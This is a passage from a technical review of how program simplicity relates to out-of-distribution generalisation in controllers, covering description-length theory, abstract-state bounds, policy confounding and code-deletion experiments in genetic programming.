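In the corridor example, the shortcut `move right` fits every training level, so its excess is zero, N_min is infinite, and more levels of the same kind never displace it. If the goal is instead on the left in 2% of the levels, the best fixed prediction gives "right" a probability of 98%. It then needs an average of 0.14 bits per level to encode the correct direction, while the goal-seeking program needs none. At five bits per token, the goal-seeking program is 5 bits longer than the shortcut in the language with a direction operation and 35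 bits longer in the language without one. Ignoring the few bits needed to state the 98%, the goal-seeking program gives the shorter total description after about 35 levels in the first language and about 250 in the second. This is consistent with the CoinRun result, in which moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, although nobody measured description lengths in that experiment.

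Under the same formula, more varied training environments help because they make the shortcut less reliable, which raises its excess and lowers N_min. Marty and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that pretraining on diverse data lowers L(p) for the robust model because the network has already learned part of what it needs.

### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues built an image task in which they could adjust how complex and how predictive each cue was. A network receives a 32 × 32 image of a handwritten digit and predicts whether the digit is 5 or more. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In one, digits labelled "5 or more" are red and the rest are green, and in the other the colours are reversed.

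Some images also carry a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels in the rightmost column. Each environment has its own bank of K random patterns. A watermark alone doesn't predict the label, but it identifies the environment, and the environment and colour together determine the label. A network has to memorise all 2K patterns to use this cue fully.

To compare the shortcut and robust models, the researchers used images without watermarks and took three quarters of them from one environment, so colour matched the label about 75% of the time while shape always did. To compare the robust and environment-specific models, they took equal numbers of images from the two environments, which made colour useless without the watermark. For this second comparison, they also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time, and used 50 patterns per environment.

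They estimated L(p) by prequential coding, which avoids writing out the network's weights. The sender and receiver agree on a training algorithm in advance. The sender encodes the first label with the untrained network, both sides train on that label, and the sender uses the updated network to encode the next one. By the end, the receiver has the data needed to train the final network without any further message. The early labels take more bits than they would with the final network, and the sum of these extra bits is the estimate of L(p). If each of the first 300 labels takes one extra bit and later labels take none, the estimate is 300 bits. Retraining after every label would take too long, so the researchers retrained only at exponentially spaced data sizes.

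By this measure, a model is simple if the network learns it from few examples, which is different from having a short program. For example, a one-line program can check whether the number of 1s among twenty inputs is odd, but neural networks usually need a great many examples to learn that rule.

To find the cost of using one cue, the researchers trained networks on images in which they had shuffled all the other cues. The candidates included partly trained networks, since a network may learn the rough outline of a digit before the details. The predicted crossover is the data size at which the lowest-cost candidate switches from one cue to another. To find the observed crossover, they trained new networks on the full images and then shuffled one cue at a time across the test images. The network relied on the cue whose shuffling reduced accuracy most.

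Across all settings, predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976 and were close in absolute size. Making colour less reliable caused networks to switch to shape sooner, and enlarging the watermark banks delayed the switch away from shape. When watermarks were present, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate data sizes and then fell, as the theory predicts.

This strongly supports the theory within the task, but the predictions came from the learning curves of the same kind of network. The result therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each cue alone predicts which cue it will use when both are available, but not that the length of a program's text would also predict this. The method also requires an experimenter to know the cues and shuffle them separately, which is rarely possible in a real deployment.

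All the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Their switches were more gradual than predicted, because a network can use two cues at once, whereas each candidate in the theory relies on a separate set of cues. A more serious limitation for controllers is that the images do not depend on the network's answers. A controller's actions determine which states it encounters, so the reliability of a cue can change as the controller learns.

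### Abstract states and the warm–cold game

In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) study agents that act under changes in start states and scale. The rules for transitions, rewards and observations stay fixed.

Their main example is based on the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves up, down, left or right on an infinite grid in search of a goal. It never observes its position, only "warm" after a move that brings it closer to the goal and "cold" after a move that takes it farther away. In training the agent starts within three steps of the goal, and in testing it starts much farther away, for example 50 steps.

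Mustakim and Lehnert describe a controller that needs to distinguish only eight directions of travel. If moving up was warm and moving right was warm, the goal lies up and to the right, no matter how far away it is. An agent that instead learned the best action for each position would have no basis for choosing an action at distance 50.

They formalise this with a state abstraction, a function φ that sorts histories into groups called abstract states. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. The agent chooses its action based only on the current abstract state. It plans with an abstract model, which gives the expected reward and the probability of moving to each abstract state after each action.

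Merging histories usually makes this model inaccurate. Earlier theories often required the error to be small for every history, which rules out very small abstractions. Mustakim and Lehnert instead average the errors, weighting each by how often the agent visits the state and takes the action. Suppose an agent walks 100 steps along a corridor to a reward, and an abstraction merges all 100 positions into one state. The abstract model gives a 1% chance of reaching the reward at each step, which is nearly right for the first 99 positions but badly wrong for the last. If we measure the transition error as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is at most 2, the largest error is 1.98, but the average over equally weighted visits is about 0.04.

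### The bound on test loss

Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of policy π from the test start states. Let π* be the optimal policy there, and π_φ the policy that is optimal in the abstract model of the training task. The theorem states that

J(π*) − J(π_φ) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_d [ ‖ε_r‖_d + (γ/2) V_max ‖ε_p‖_d + ‖ε_r^OOD‖_d + (γ/2) V_max ‖ε_p^OOD‖_d ]

Here γ is the discount factor and V_max is the largest possible return, or the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. The double bars denote the weighted average of absolute errors just described. The sum runs over two sets of weights, the visits made by π* and by π_φ, both from the test start states. For the two OOD terms, the weights of all histories in a group are added.

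| Error | What causes it |
|---|---|
| ε_r, reward approximation | Merged histories give different rewards for the same action |
| ε_p, transition approximation | Merged histories lead to the abstract states with different probabilities |
| ε_r^OOD, reward change | An abstract state has different expected rewards in training and testing |
| ε_p^OOD, transition change | An abstract state has different transition probabilities in training and testing |

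The total variation penalty would be at its maximum in the warm–cold game, because no start state occurs in both training and testing. This bound can still be small, because it compares the two tasks after φ has merged their histories. The OOD terms are small if "the goal is up and to the right" has almost the same consequences near the goal and far from it.

But the bound is very loose for long tasks. Suppose the largest reward is 1 and the only error is a transition error of 0.01 under both sets of weights. With γ = 0.9, the bound limits the loss to 0.9 out of a possible return of 10, which is informative. With γ = 0.99, which gives weight to rewards about a hundred steps away, the limit is 99 out of a possible 100. Tasks on larger maps tend to need long horizons, so the theorem is least informative in the cases that motivate it. It is more useful for identifying how a controller can fail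 than for guaranteeing a level of performance.

### Does the number of abstract states have to be small?

The theorem does not contain the number of abstract states. Mustakim and Lehnert introduce that number, k, in a corollary, and conclude that a small, finite set of abstract states is necessary for generalising to more complex tasks. The corollary limits the loss, up to constant factors, by

1/k^|A| + (1 − u)ε + u + B, where u = (k − 1)/(T + k − 1)

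|A| is the number of actions, T is the number of training steps, ε is the remaining error in abstract states the agent visited during training, and B covers the difference between the abstract training and test tasks. The quantity u is the expected share of test visits that fall in abstract states the agent never visited in training. With 1000 training steps, u is 0.7% for 8 abstract states and 50% for 1000. The first term falls as k grows while u rises, so the total is U-shaped and an intermediate k is best.

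The proof does not support the first term. The appendix derives a limit of k^(−1/|A|) for the reward error, which shrinks far more slowly than the corollary states. With four actions and eight abstract states, the derived limit is 0.59, while the corollary's is 0.0002. For the transition error, the appendix derives k^(−1/(k|A|)), which approaches 1 as k grows, so it gives no reason to expect more abstract states to reduce this error. Splitting groups more finely can reduce approximation errors, but the appendix does not establish how quickly.

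The formula for u also depends on strong assumptions. It treats training visits as independent draws, although successive steps of an episode depend on each other. It also assumes that the training and test visit frequencies are drawn separately and uniformly from all possible frequencies, so a state that is common in training is no more likely than any other to be common in testing. In real tasks the two sets of frequencies are often related, and the share of unfamiliar visits could be much lower or much higher than u.

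The claim of necessity depends most heavily on the assumption that the agent behaves arbitrarily in any abstract state it has not visited. An agent can visit only finitely many abstract states in a finite training run, so if it has infinitely many and must learn each one separately, it can never learn good behaviour for all of them. This argument is valid for a lookup table but not for a controller that computes its action from a formula. For example, a controller that compares two coordinates and moves towards the larger can act correctly for numbers it has never encountered.

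The main experiment uses such a lookup table, with an abstraction that keeps only the last few steps of the history. The researchers recorded how often each action was optimal for every string of recent actions and observations that can arise within a fixed number of steps from the starting points used in training. They then started the agent 50 steps from the goal and counted its suboptimal moves. The agent chose at random when a string was missing from the table.

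Keeping one or two steps worked poorly because such a short record often doesn't show the goal's direction. Keeping about four steps worked best, and longer records made the agent worse. Even with long records, the agent rarely chose wrongly when it found its string in the table, so nearly all of the decline came from missing strings. An agent that looked up the last four steps whenever a longer string was missing would probably avoid most of this loss while keeping a much larger set of abstract states.

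The best setting did not use a tiny abstraction either. With four actions and two observations, four steps can produce up to 8^4 = 4,096 strings, though the grid's geometry rules out many of them. The experiment supports an intermediate size for this kind of table, but it does not test the eight-direction controller.

Counting abstract states also leaves out the complexity of φ. Any deterministic controller with four actions sorts all histories into at most four groups, according to the action it takes. In the corridor, the 71-token table has two groups, levels where it moves right and levels where it stays put, and the goal-seeking program also has two. The number of groups therefore does not distinguish memorising from seeking the goal. A controller needs only these groups to act, although they need not predict rewards and transitions as the theorem requires.

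The problem is clearer in tasks that require counting, such as recognising a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, an example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). No machine with a finite number of memory states can do this for every length. A robot has the same difficulty if it must walk to the end of an unmarked corridor and then take exactly the same number of steps back. A short program with an unbounded counter solves the task for corridors of any length.

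Mustakim and Lehnert compare abstract states to working memory and to the internal states of a Turing machine. If abstract states are the robot's only memory, no finite set is large enough for this task. If φ can read the whole history, two abstract states ("keep walking" and "stop") are enough, but φ then does the counting, and the number of abstract states does not reflect that computation.

### Merging states that need different actions

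Reducing the number of abstract states helps only if the merged histories require the same action. Mustakim and Lehnert give a simple example in which an agent sees a sign at the start that shows whether to go left or right. Three abstract states are enough, one for each sign and one for the goal, and an agent trained near the goal then succeeds from any distance. Merging the states for the two signs would give a smaller abstraction, but the agent could no longer know which way to go.

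An abstraction's size does not guarantee success, even if the abstraction merges the right histories. If the agent trains only from starts where the sign points right, it never learns what to do when the sign points left. The abstraction still has the same three states, and the failure comes entirely from the choice of training starts.

A harmful merger can be impossible to detect from the agent's usual behaviour. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a maze that ends in a green goal and a purple goal. A coloured signal at the start indicates the correct goal, and the agent is supposed to remember it. A trained agent takes a different path after each signal, so it can forget the signal and still choose correctly based on its location.

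The researchers then added ice that pushed agents from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO started choosing the wrong goal because they had learned a simpler representation, containing only the location, that was valid on their usual paths. Both paths were possible in the original maze, so the ice changed which combinations of signal and location the agents met, but not which goal was correct.

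Suau and colleagues prove that a representation that only has to work along one policy's usual paths never needs more variables than one that works everywhere, and sometimes needs fewer. They call the underlying problem policy confounding, because the policy itself creates the correlation between location and signal. Earlier researchers had found agents relying similarly on timers, their own posture or their previous actions. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up paper, cites five studies that report the effect.

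This matters for the bound because Mustakim and Lehnert weight errors by visits. On the usual paths through the maze, forgetting the signal adds no error, since the agent never reaches the "green" path after a purple signal. The theorem uses visits from the test task, so its bound would include the error once the ice was present. Someone with only the training visits would find a smaller abstraction with zero weighted error. Mustakim and Lehnert acknowledge a similar dependence in their corridor example, where a policy that always walks away from the reward makes a single abstract state appear sufficient.

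Broader experience prevented the failure in several cases. Suau and colleagues also trained agents with DQN, an algorithm that learns from stored experience. These agents handled the ice well when they stored 100,000 experiences, but performed worse on it when they stored only the latest 10,000, which came mostly from the final policy. PPO agents also coped with the ice when random actions replaced 20% of their choices during training. In another maze, where the agent had to collect a key before reaching a door, random actions did not always prevent the failure.

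### What has to stay the same

Each theory connects complexity with transfer through something that training and test environments share.

| | Marty and colleagues | Mustakim and Lehnert |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of complexity | Bits needed to learn the model | Number of abstract states |
| What has to stay the same | The relation between the robust cue and the label | The rewards and transitions of each abstract state |
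| Risk of too little complexity | Reliance on a shortcut | Merging histories that need different actions |
| Risk of too much complexity | Reliance on details of the training environments | Meeting abstract states that training never reached |

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger assumption, that the true model is the simplest of all those that fit the training distribution perfectly. If it is simpler than every alternative by at least a fixed amount, a learner with a suitable complexity penalty finds it, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/n for n training examples. The assumption rules out any shortcut that fits the training distribution perfectly and is simpler than the true model. It is false in the corridor, where `move right` is the shortest program that fits.

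To support the assumption, Ge and colleagues trained small networks to copy three numbers from input to output. The training inputs lay near four corners of a cube and the test inputs near the other four. Networks that copied correctly at all eight corners had smaller weights than networks trained to copy at the first four and do something else at the others. But each incorrect network had to learn two rules, one for each set of corners, so the comparison never included an incorrect rule that was simpler than copying.

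Yang and colleagues prove a result for the opposite case, in which a short rule is a warning sign. Suppose the correct answer depends only on part of the input, and take the shortest rule that fits the training data using only that part. Any shorter rule that fits the data must change its answer on at least one training case when the irrelevant part is removed. If its answers all stayed the same, it would fit the data using only the relevant part, so it could not be shorter than the shortest such rule.

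They also prove that a rule which fits the training data and ignores the irrelevant part of each input is correct on every new input whose relevant part occurred in training. This guarantee does not depend on the rule's length, so removing irrelevant inputs can protect a controller even if the resulting rule is longer.

Yang and colleagues illustrated the difference by training six-layer transformer language models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One version read the entire calculation at each step, and the other read only the current subproblem. Both were nearly perfect on new calculations of up to 595 tokens, the limit used in training. On longer ones, the version that read everything became much less accurate. The restricted version remained accurate until calculations were more than five times the training limit, when some subproblems were longer than any in training.

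## Experiments that shrink evolved programs

Researchers can check whether length itself matters by shortening a working program and retesting it. Genetic programming (GP) suits this experiment because it often produces programs much longer than their tasks require. Most of these experiments use programs that compute an output from an input, such as the median of a set of numbers, and test them on new cases from the training distribution. The results are therefore indirect evidence about controllers in new environments, but the experiments come closer to a causal test than comparisons of unrelated programs do.

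### Why evolved programs grow

In the usual form of GP, each program is a tree. The tree for 3 × (x + 2) has a multiplication at its root and two branches, the number 3 and the sum x + 2. A program's size is the number of nodes in its tree, which is five in this example.

A run starts with a population of random trees. The system scores every tree on the training cases and picks parents, favoring those that score well. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a branch from another, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats, often for a hundred generations or more.

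After a while, the average size of evolved programs usually rises much faster than their performance improves. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) describes five theories of why this happens, and several of them may be true at once. One is that any function has far more long versions than short ones, since x can also be written as x + 0 or x + 0 + 0, so a search that drifts among equally good programs will drift towards long ones.

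Other theories start from the fact that crossover usually damages a good program. If half of a tree's branches have no effect, about half of the crossovers hit one of them and leave the offspring as good as its parent, so useless code protects the useful code around it. Inactive branches also tend to lie near the tips of the tree, where branches are small. Replacing one with a larger branch doesn't change the score, so the offspring that keep their parent's score are on average a little larger than the parent. Crossover also produces many tiny trees that are too simple to score well, and selection removes them, which raises the average size further.

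*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites an early finding by Tackett that programs grow in proportion to selection pressure and do not bloat when selection ignores fitness completely.

If these theories are right, much of the excess code in a tree doesn't affect its output, so deleting it would shorten the program without changing its score on any test.

### Deleting code from finished programs

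*Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) reports the most informative deletion experiment. Its programs were in Push, a language designed for genetic programming. A Push instruction takes its arguments from stacks, one for each type of data, and puts its result on a stack. If the arguments are missing, it does nothing. Any sequence of instructions is therefore a valid program, so a random deletion never causes a syntax error.

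The researchers used 24 problems based on homework from introductory programming courses, such as computing a Scrabble score. Earlier evolutionary runs had produced 899 programs that passed every training case for their problem. Of these, 586 also passed every unseen test case and 313 failed at least one.

Each simplification step made a small random deletion and ran the shorter program on the training cases. The procedure kept the deletion if the error on every case was unchanged, and otherwise restored the previous version. It stopped after 10,000 steps. Because random deletions can produce different final programs, the researchers repeated the procedure 100 times for each program with each of five methods, which gave about 450,000 simplified programs.

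One method worked on the program's text. In 80% of its steps it removed one or two instructions, constants or blocks, and in the rest it removed a pair of parentheses. The other four worked on the linear genome from which PushGP builds the program, silencing a few genes at a time. Two could also reactivate a silenced gene, which helps when an early deletion blocks better ones, and two could replace an instruction with one that does nothing.

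Most programs shrank to half their original size or less. The table counts the simplified programs by their results on the unseen test cases.

| Before simplification | Failed afterwards | Passed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 313 programs that failed | 102,617 | 53,787 |
| 586 programs that passed | 3,735 | 289,265 |

The share that passed rose from 65% to 76%. About 34% of the simplifications of failing programs repaired them, while only 1.3% of the simplifications of successful programs broke them. This is much better evidence than a correlation between size and success, because it compares two versions of the same program, in the same language and with the same perfect training score.

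Each of the 53,787 repairs must have removed or disabled code that changed the output on at least one unseen case but did not affect the training errors. Deleting code that has no effect on any input would shorten a program without repairing it. Suppose a program for finding the smallest of four numbers contains an extra instruction that makes the answer wrong whenever the first number is above 90. If no training case starts with such a number, the procedure can delete the instruction and correct every unseen case that does.

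The same rule can remove code that a program needs. One of the six programs for the Double Letters problem passed the unseen tests before simplification, but only 37 of its 100 simplifications by the text method and 45 of the 100 by the simplest genome method still passed. The test cases evidently exercised something that the training cases did not. Double Letters was the only problem on which simplification lowered the success rate.

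### What the pooled results leave open

Comparing the five methods gives another reason to doubt that the shortest version is the best. For each problem, Helmuth and colleagues ranked the methods by average program size and by the share of programs that passed the unseen tests. In the table, rank 1 is the smallest size or the highest share.

| Method | Average rank for size | Average rank for unseen tests |
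|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.87 | 3.67 |
| Genome, with reactivation and replacement | 2.13 | 2.73 |
| Genome, with reactivation | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| Genome, with replacement | 3.60 | 3.29 |
| Genome, silencing only | 4.60 | 3.33 |
| No simplification | 6.00 | 4.96 |

In every pairing of the four genome methods, the one that produced smaller programs did better on unseen tests. But the text method produced the smallest programs and came last of the five. A likely explanation is that it can delete parentheses, which count towards size, and that many of these were unrelated to overfitting. Kendall's τ between program size and test performance across the five methods is only −0.2, where −1 would mean that smaller was always better. The differences in test performance were not statistically significant, so the ranking is weak evidence either way.

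The rise from 65% to 76% counts every program equally, so the problems that evolution solved most often affect it most. Seven problems supplied 620 of the 899 programs, while eleven others supplied only 64, including two with one program each. The improvement doesn't depend entirely on this weighting, because all five methods also ranked significantly better than no simplification in ranks that count each problem equally. The number of trials also exaggerates the amount of evidence, since all the repairs started from the same 313 programs.

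A bigger weakness in the claim that size predicts success is that it rests on results pooled across problems. Simplified versions of failing programs were much more likely to pass when they had fewer than about 25 instructions, constants and blocks. But the five problems with the worst results on unseen tests were among those with the largest simplified programs, so differences in difficulty may explain the pattern. Comparing simplified programs within each problem would show whether size matters apart from difficulty.

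The benchmark generates most of its training and test cases at random, so these are held-out tests. A program passes only if it gets every case right, so one that went from a single wrong answer to none counts as repaired, just like one that went from hundreds to none.

### Penalising size during the search

Researchers can also discourage long programs while evolution is running. The classic method, parsimony pressure, subtracts a penalty from each program's fitness:

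selection fitness = fitness − c × size

Suppose a program's score is its fitness minus c times its number of nodes. A program with a fitness of 90 and 200 nodes then outscores one with a fitness of 85 and 50 nodes by 88 to 84.5 when c is 0.01, but loses to it by 80 to 70 when c is 0.1. Dabhi and Chaudhary note that the right value of c depends on the problem, and that a large value produces tiny, inaccurate programs. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) describes two alternatives that don't need this constant. One compares sizes only when two programs have equal fitness, and the other treats size and fitness as separate objectives and keeps programs that offer different compromises between them.

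In *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure*, Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues (2006) tested the tie-breaking version on six classification data sets, including medical diagnoses, credit approvals and spam. They ran evolution 100 times per setting, each time with 1000 programs for 100 generations, and measured errors on data the run had not used. In some settings, they also set aside a third of the training data as a validation set for choosing the final program.

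On the breast cancer data, the average tree had 83 nodes without size pressure, 22 with it, and 6.5 with both size pressure and a validation set. The test errors were 3.4%, 3.5% and 3.3%, respectively. On the credit data, the average sizes in the same three conditions were 175, 142 and 55 nodes, and the test errors were 29.3%, 29.1% and 29.6%. Size pressure alone changed the average test error by at most 0.6 percentage points on any of the six data sets, lowering it on three and raising it on three.

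The generalisation gap alone would have made the smaller programs look better than they were. On the credit data, the gap fell from 6.6 points in the original setting to 3.9 points with both changes, but only because the training error rose from 22.7% to 25.7%.

However, the size pressure was mild. It affected selection only when two programs had exactly the same training error, and the original setting already favoured the smaller program when breaking ties for the final choice. The experiment shows that these trees could lose a great deal of code without harm, but it provides little evidence about stronger penalties.

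Other experiments with size limits have had mixed results. Gagné and colleagues cite several papers that reported better generalisation with parsimony pressure, and one by Cavaretta and Chellapilla (1999) in which a bias towards simple solutions sometimes increased the error on new data. Magessi (2024), in *Controlling Functional Complexity for Overfitting Avoidance in Genetic Programming*, reviews work on Tarpeian control, which penalises some larger-than-average programs. It improved accuracy on some regression problems and reduced it on others, especially when it penalised a large share of these programs. Magessi also cites studies of operator equalisation, which controls how many programs of each size may enter the population. It removed bloat, but the programs still overfitted.

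Rosca (1996), in *Generality Versus Size in Genetic Programming*, studied how size, generalisation and modularity were related in programs evolved to control a Pac-Man agent in a changing, partly random game environment. Helmuth and colleagues cite this paper as empirical support for the view that smaller programs are more likely to generalise. A relation between size and generalisation across evolved programs is weaker evidence than an experiment that deletes code from a program.

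A change in training can also affect both size and generalisation. In *An Exploration of Generalization and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, Gonçalves (2016) varied the subset of training data used during evolution. The resulting programs generalised better and were much smaller, although the experiment intervened on the data. Someone who saw only the finished programs might conclude that their small size made them generalise better.

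### Simple functions with long programs

Sambo and colleagues argue that controlling size often fails because a size limit may remove a long sum that describes a straight line but keep a short expression that oscillates rapidly, such as sin(9x).

Their own method uses the time a computer needs to evaluate a program, which depends on the number of operations and how long each one takes. The system evaluates many programs in parallel, and each joins the breeding population as soon as it finishes if it is accurate enough, so quick programs can start reproducing earlier. On six regression problems, this parallel method produced more accurate models than both standard GP and GP with size control. The models were simpler than those from standard GP but more complex than those from GP with size control, which had lost accuracy on the test data. Penalising evaluation time directly gave better results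 than penalising size, but the models were still less accurate than those from the parallel method.

In *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010) set out to measure these three properties separately, though researchers had often assumed that they go together. They started from evidence that removing bloat does not necessarily remove overfitting, and vice versa.

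Their measure of bloat compares growth in size with improvement in error. If s(g) is the average size in generation g and e(g) the average training error, then

bloat(g) = [(s(g) − s(0)) / s(0)] ÷ [(e(0) − e(g)) / e(0)]

If average size rises from 20 to 100 nodes while average error falls from 10 to 5, size has grown by 400% and error has fallen by 50%, so the bloat is 8.

The measure of overfitting follows the best program of each generation. It is zero if the test error is below the training error, or if the test error is the lowest so far. Otherwise,

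overfitting(g) = |test error − training error| now − |test error − training error| at the best earlier test result

Suppose the best earlier program had a training error of 8 and a test error of 10, and a later program has a training error of 5 and a test error of 10.1. The gap between test and training error has grown from 2 to 5.1, so the overfitting is 3.1, even though the test error has risen by only 0.1. Most of the 3.1 comes from the improvement in training, so a correlation between complexity and this measure need not mean that complex programs do much worse on new data.

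For functional complexity, the method sorts the training cases by one input, joins the program's successive outputs with straight lines, and adds up the changes in slope:

|s₁ − s₂| + |s₂ − s₃| + |s₃ − s₄| + …

It repeats this for each input and combines the results. For a single input with values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the outputs 0, 2, 4 and 6 have a constant slope of 2 and a complexity of 0. The outputs 0, 2, 0 and 2 have slopes of 2, −2 and 2, and a complexity of 8.

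With several inputs, the measure can be large even when the function is flat. For example, the function x₁ + x₂ is a flat plane. At the inputs (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 0), sorted by x₁, its outputs are 0, 6 and 2, so the slopes are 6 and −4, which differ by 10. The apparent bend comes entirely from the changes in x₂. Sambo and colleagues also criticise the way the measure averages over inputs, and point out that in the 2010 results a lower value did not necessarily go with less overfitting.

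*An empirical study of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting* (2011) compared this slope measure with one based on how irregular a function is at each point, and found that both were generally poor indicators of overfitting. The second measure seemed useful only in extreme cases.

Minimising functional complexity during evolution has worked better. *Soft target and functional complexity reduction* (2021) uses a measure that compares distances between inputs with distances between outputs, so a function counts as simple if similar inputs give similar outputs. Minimising this measure often reduced overfitting but never eliminated it. Combining it with a second technique, which uses the outputs of earlier models when scoring new ones, eliminated overfitting on all the test problems. Program size did not correlate with generalisation in these experiments.

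Magessi used a modified slope measure that skips inputs the program doesn't use and takes averages, so that larger data sets do not automatically give larger values. Magessi selected programs in two rounds, one based on error and the other on complexity, and measured overfitting by the generalisation gap. On eight regression data sets, this method reduced overfitting compared with standard GP, and complexity was correlated with overfitting. Magessi stresses that any reduction in complexity has to be weighed against predictive accuracy.

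### Why deletion helped in one case and size limits often did not

The results are compatible, given what the removed code was doing. In tree-based GP, much of the excess code has no effect on the output, so removing it shortens the program without changing its test error. This may explain much of what Gagné and colleagues found. Helmuth and colleagues note that most earlier simplification methods used algebra that preserves the output for every input, and so could not have affected generalisation.

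Unlike tree-based programs, PushGP programs do not generally tend to grow, so their excess code may be of a different kind. Some of it had no effect on the training errors but changed the programs' output on other inputs, and deleting this code repaired the programs.

An overfitted regression formula may have no such surplus. If its curve oscillates rapidly and passes close to every noisy training point, every part of the formula may contribute to the fit. The deletion rule would then remove nothing, because any deletion would change the training errors. A size penalty might not eliminate the formula either, since it can be very short.

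The two kinds of task also differ in noise. In Helmuth's problems, every input has an exact answer, and all the programs studied had a perfect training score. In regression with noisy data, a program can keep reducing its training error by fitting the noise. Choosing a smoother function may then require a higher training error, which Helmuth's procedure never allows.

### From input-output programs to controllers

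The deletion procedure could shrink a controller such as the 71-token table in the corridor example, where all the training levels have the goal on the right. If a step can delete the condition in front of an action, deleting the table's first condition leaves a program that always moves right. The other rows then never run, so later steps can remove them. The training results stay the same, and the program now also succeeds on new levels with the goal on the right.

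The procedure can remove the condition from the goal-seeking program `if robot < goal move right else move left` in the same way. The robot is always to the left of the goal in training, so the deletion has no effect there. The result is again `move right`, which fails when the goal is on the left. In the language with a direction operation, the procedure cannot remove anything from the equivalent program, `move direction goal`.

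| Program before deletion | Program after deletion | New levels, goal right | New levels, goal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of ten levels | `move right` | fails, then succeeds | fails before and after |
| Goal-seeking, with a condition | `move right` | succeeds before and after | succeeds, then fails |
| Goal-seeking, with direction operation | unchanged | succeeds before and after | succeeds before and after |

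A held-out test would show one repair and no damage, and only the out-of-distribution (OOD) test reveals that deletion has turned a robust controller into one that relies on a shortcut. The 1.3% breakage rate in Helmuth's experiment comes from held-out tests, so it can't be used to estimate how often simplification would break a controller in environments unlike those of training.

Controllers raise a further difficulty because their actions affect what they observe next, whereas Helmuth's programs received the same unseen inputs before and after simplification. If a deletion changes a controller's action in 1% of the situations it meets, independently at each step, the chance of at least one changed action in a 100-step episode is 63%. A single changed action can take the agent into states the original controller would never have reached.

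Shrinking a program is especially likely to remove code for recovering from mistakes. For example, a robot's program may contain a routine for backing out of corners, which the robot no longer needs in training because it has learned to avoid corners. Deleting the routine doesn't change the training return, but the robot may need it on a slippery floor. The agents that Suau and colleagues tested on ice failed for a similar reason. They had stopped using a signal that was redundant on their usual paths.

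Random environments also make the deletion test harder, because the same controller can earn different returns in two runs, so a changed return does not show that a deletion mattered. Researchers can repeat the same random events by fixing the seeds, but a deletion may then survive because those events never caused the deleted code to run. If they instead accept any deletion that lowers the return only slightly, many small losses can add up over thousands of steps. Adding disturbances to the training runs could show that recovery code is useful before the procedure deletes it, but only for the kinds of disturbance that the researchers include.

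## Evolved controllers tested in new environments

Evolving a controller in one setting and running it in another can reveal weaknesses that a held-out test misses. Researchers have done many such experiments, mostly with simulated robots, but seldom to study complexity. Their papers often omit program size, and in other cases the size stays fixed or changes together with other features of the controller.

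### A fixed structure in a rearranged room

Barate and Manzanera (2008), in *Generalization Performance of Vision Based Controllers for Mobile Robots*, evolved programs that used camera images to steer a simulated robot. The robot had to reach a target point in a closed 6-by-6-metre room without hitting any of three bookshelves. Each program was a tree of image-processing steps, such as filters and estimates of motion between frames.

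In the free version, evolution built the entire tree, which could also read the target's distance and direction and contain if-then-else tests. In the restricted version, the researchers fixed the top of the program. One vision routine detected whether an obstacle was near. If none was, the robot drove straight towards the target. Otherwise, a second vision routine steered it away from the obstacle. Evolution produced the two routines and set a few numbers, such as the robot's speed.

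Each version had about 40,000 evaluations. For the first 50 generations, the system scored programs on how closely they imitated a recorded drive by a human operator. For the next 50, it had them drive from four fixed starting points and scored them on reaching the target and avoiding obstacles. The two versions finished with comparable results, though the restricted programs generally came closer to the target and the free ones were better at avoiding obstacles.

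Barate and Manzanera then moved the bookshelves, starting points and targets, and ran the whole final population of each version in the new room. Training had used only one layout, so this was an OOD test. The restricted programs generally did better. The restricted program chosen as an example reached the target in three of four runs, while the example free program reached it in one of four. The free program still avoided obstacles, but it did not use the target's direction, so it reached the target only by chance.

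These counts are weak evidence by themselves. The researchers chose the two examples because they performed best in the new room, so the counts overstate what a user could expect from a program chosen beforehand. The samples are also very small. If four of eight runs succeed and the two programs are equally good, the restricted program would get at least three of the four successes by chance about 24% of the time. The broader comparison of the two populations is stronger evidence.

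The experiment varied structure, and the paper does not report program sizes. The fixed part of the restricted program contains the rule "drive to the target unless something is in the way", which is right in any room of this kind. The rule did not have to evolve, and adaptation to the original layout could not remove it. Fixing the rule in advance resembles adding an `approach` operation to the corridor language, and both help because the designer understands the task. Neither requires the program to be small, and a restricted program needs two vision routines, while a free one can use one. The free example failed because it left out the target's direction, which also made it simpler in one respect.

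The best programs in the original room were generally not the best in the new one, which Barate and Manzanera attribute to overlearning. Neither example was among the programs that no other program beat on both training scores, so a user choosing from that group would have missed both. Testing every generation in a second room might help, but the researchers point out that this would double the evolution time and might select programs that suit the second room by luck.

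### The ranking depends on what changes

In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) tested one set of controllers under several changes. They evolved the weights of small neural networks for a simulated Khepera, a small wheeled robot. A classical network sets the speeds of the two motors directly. A symbolic network chooses an action, such as "forward" or "left", and a number that sets how fast or how far the robot moves.

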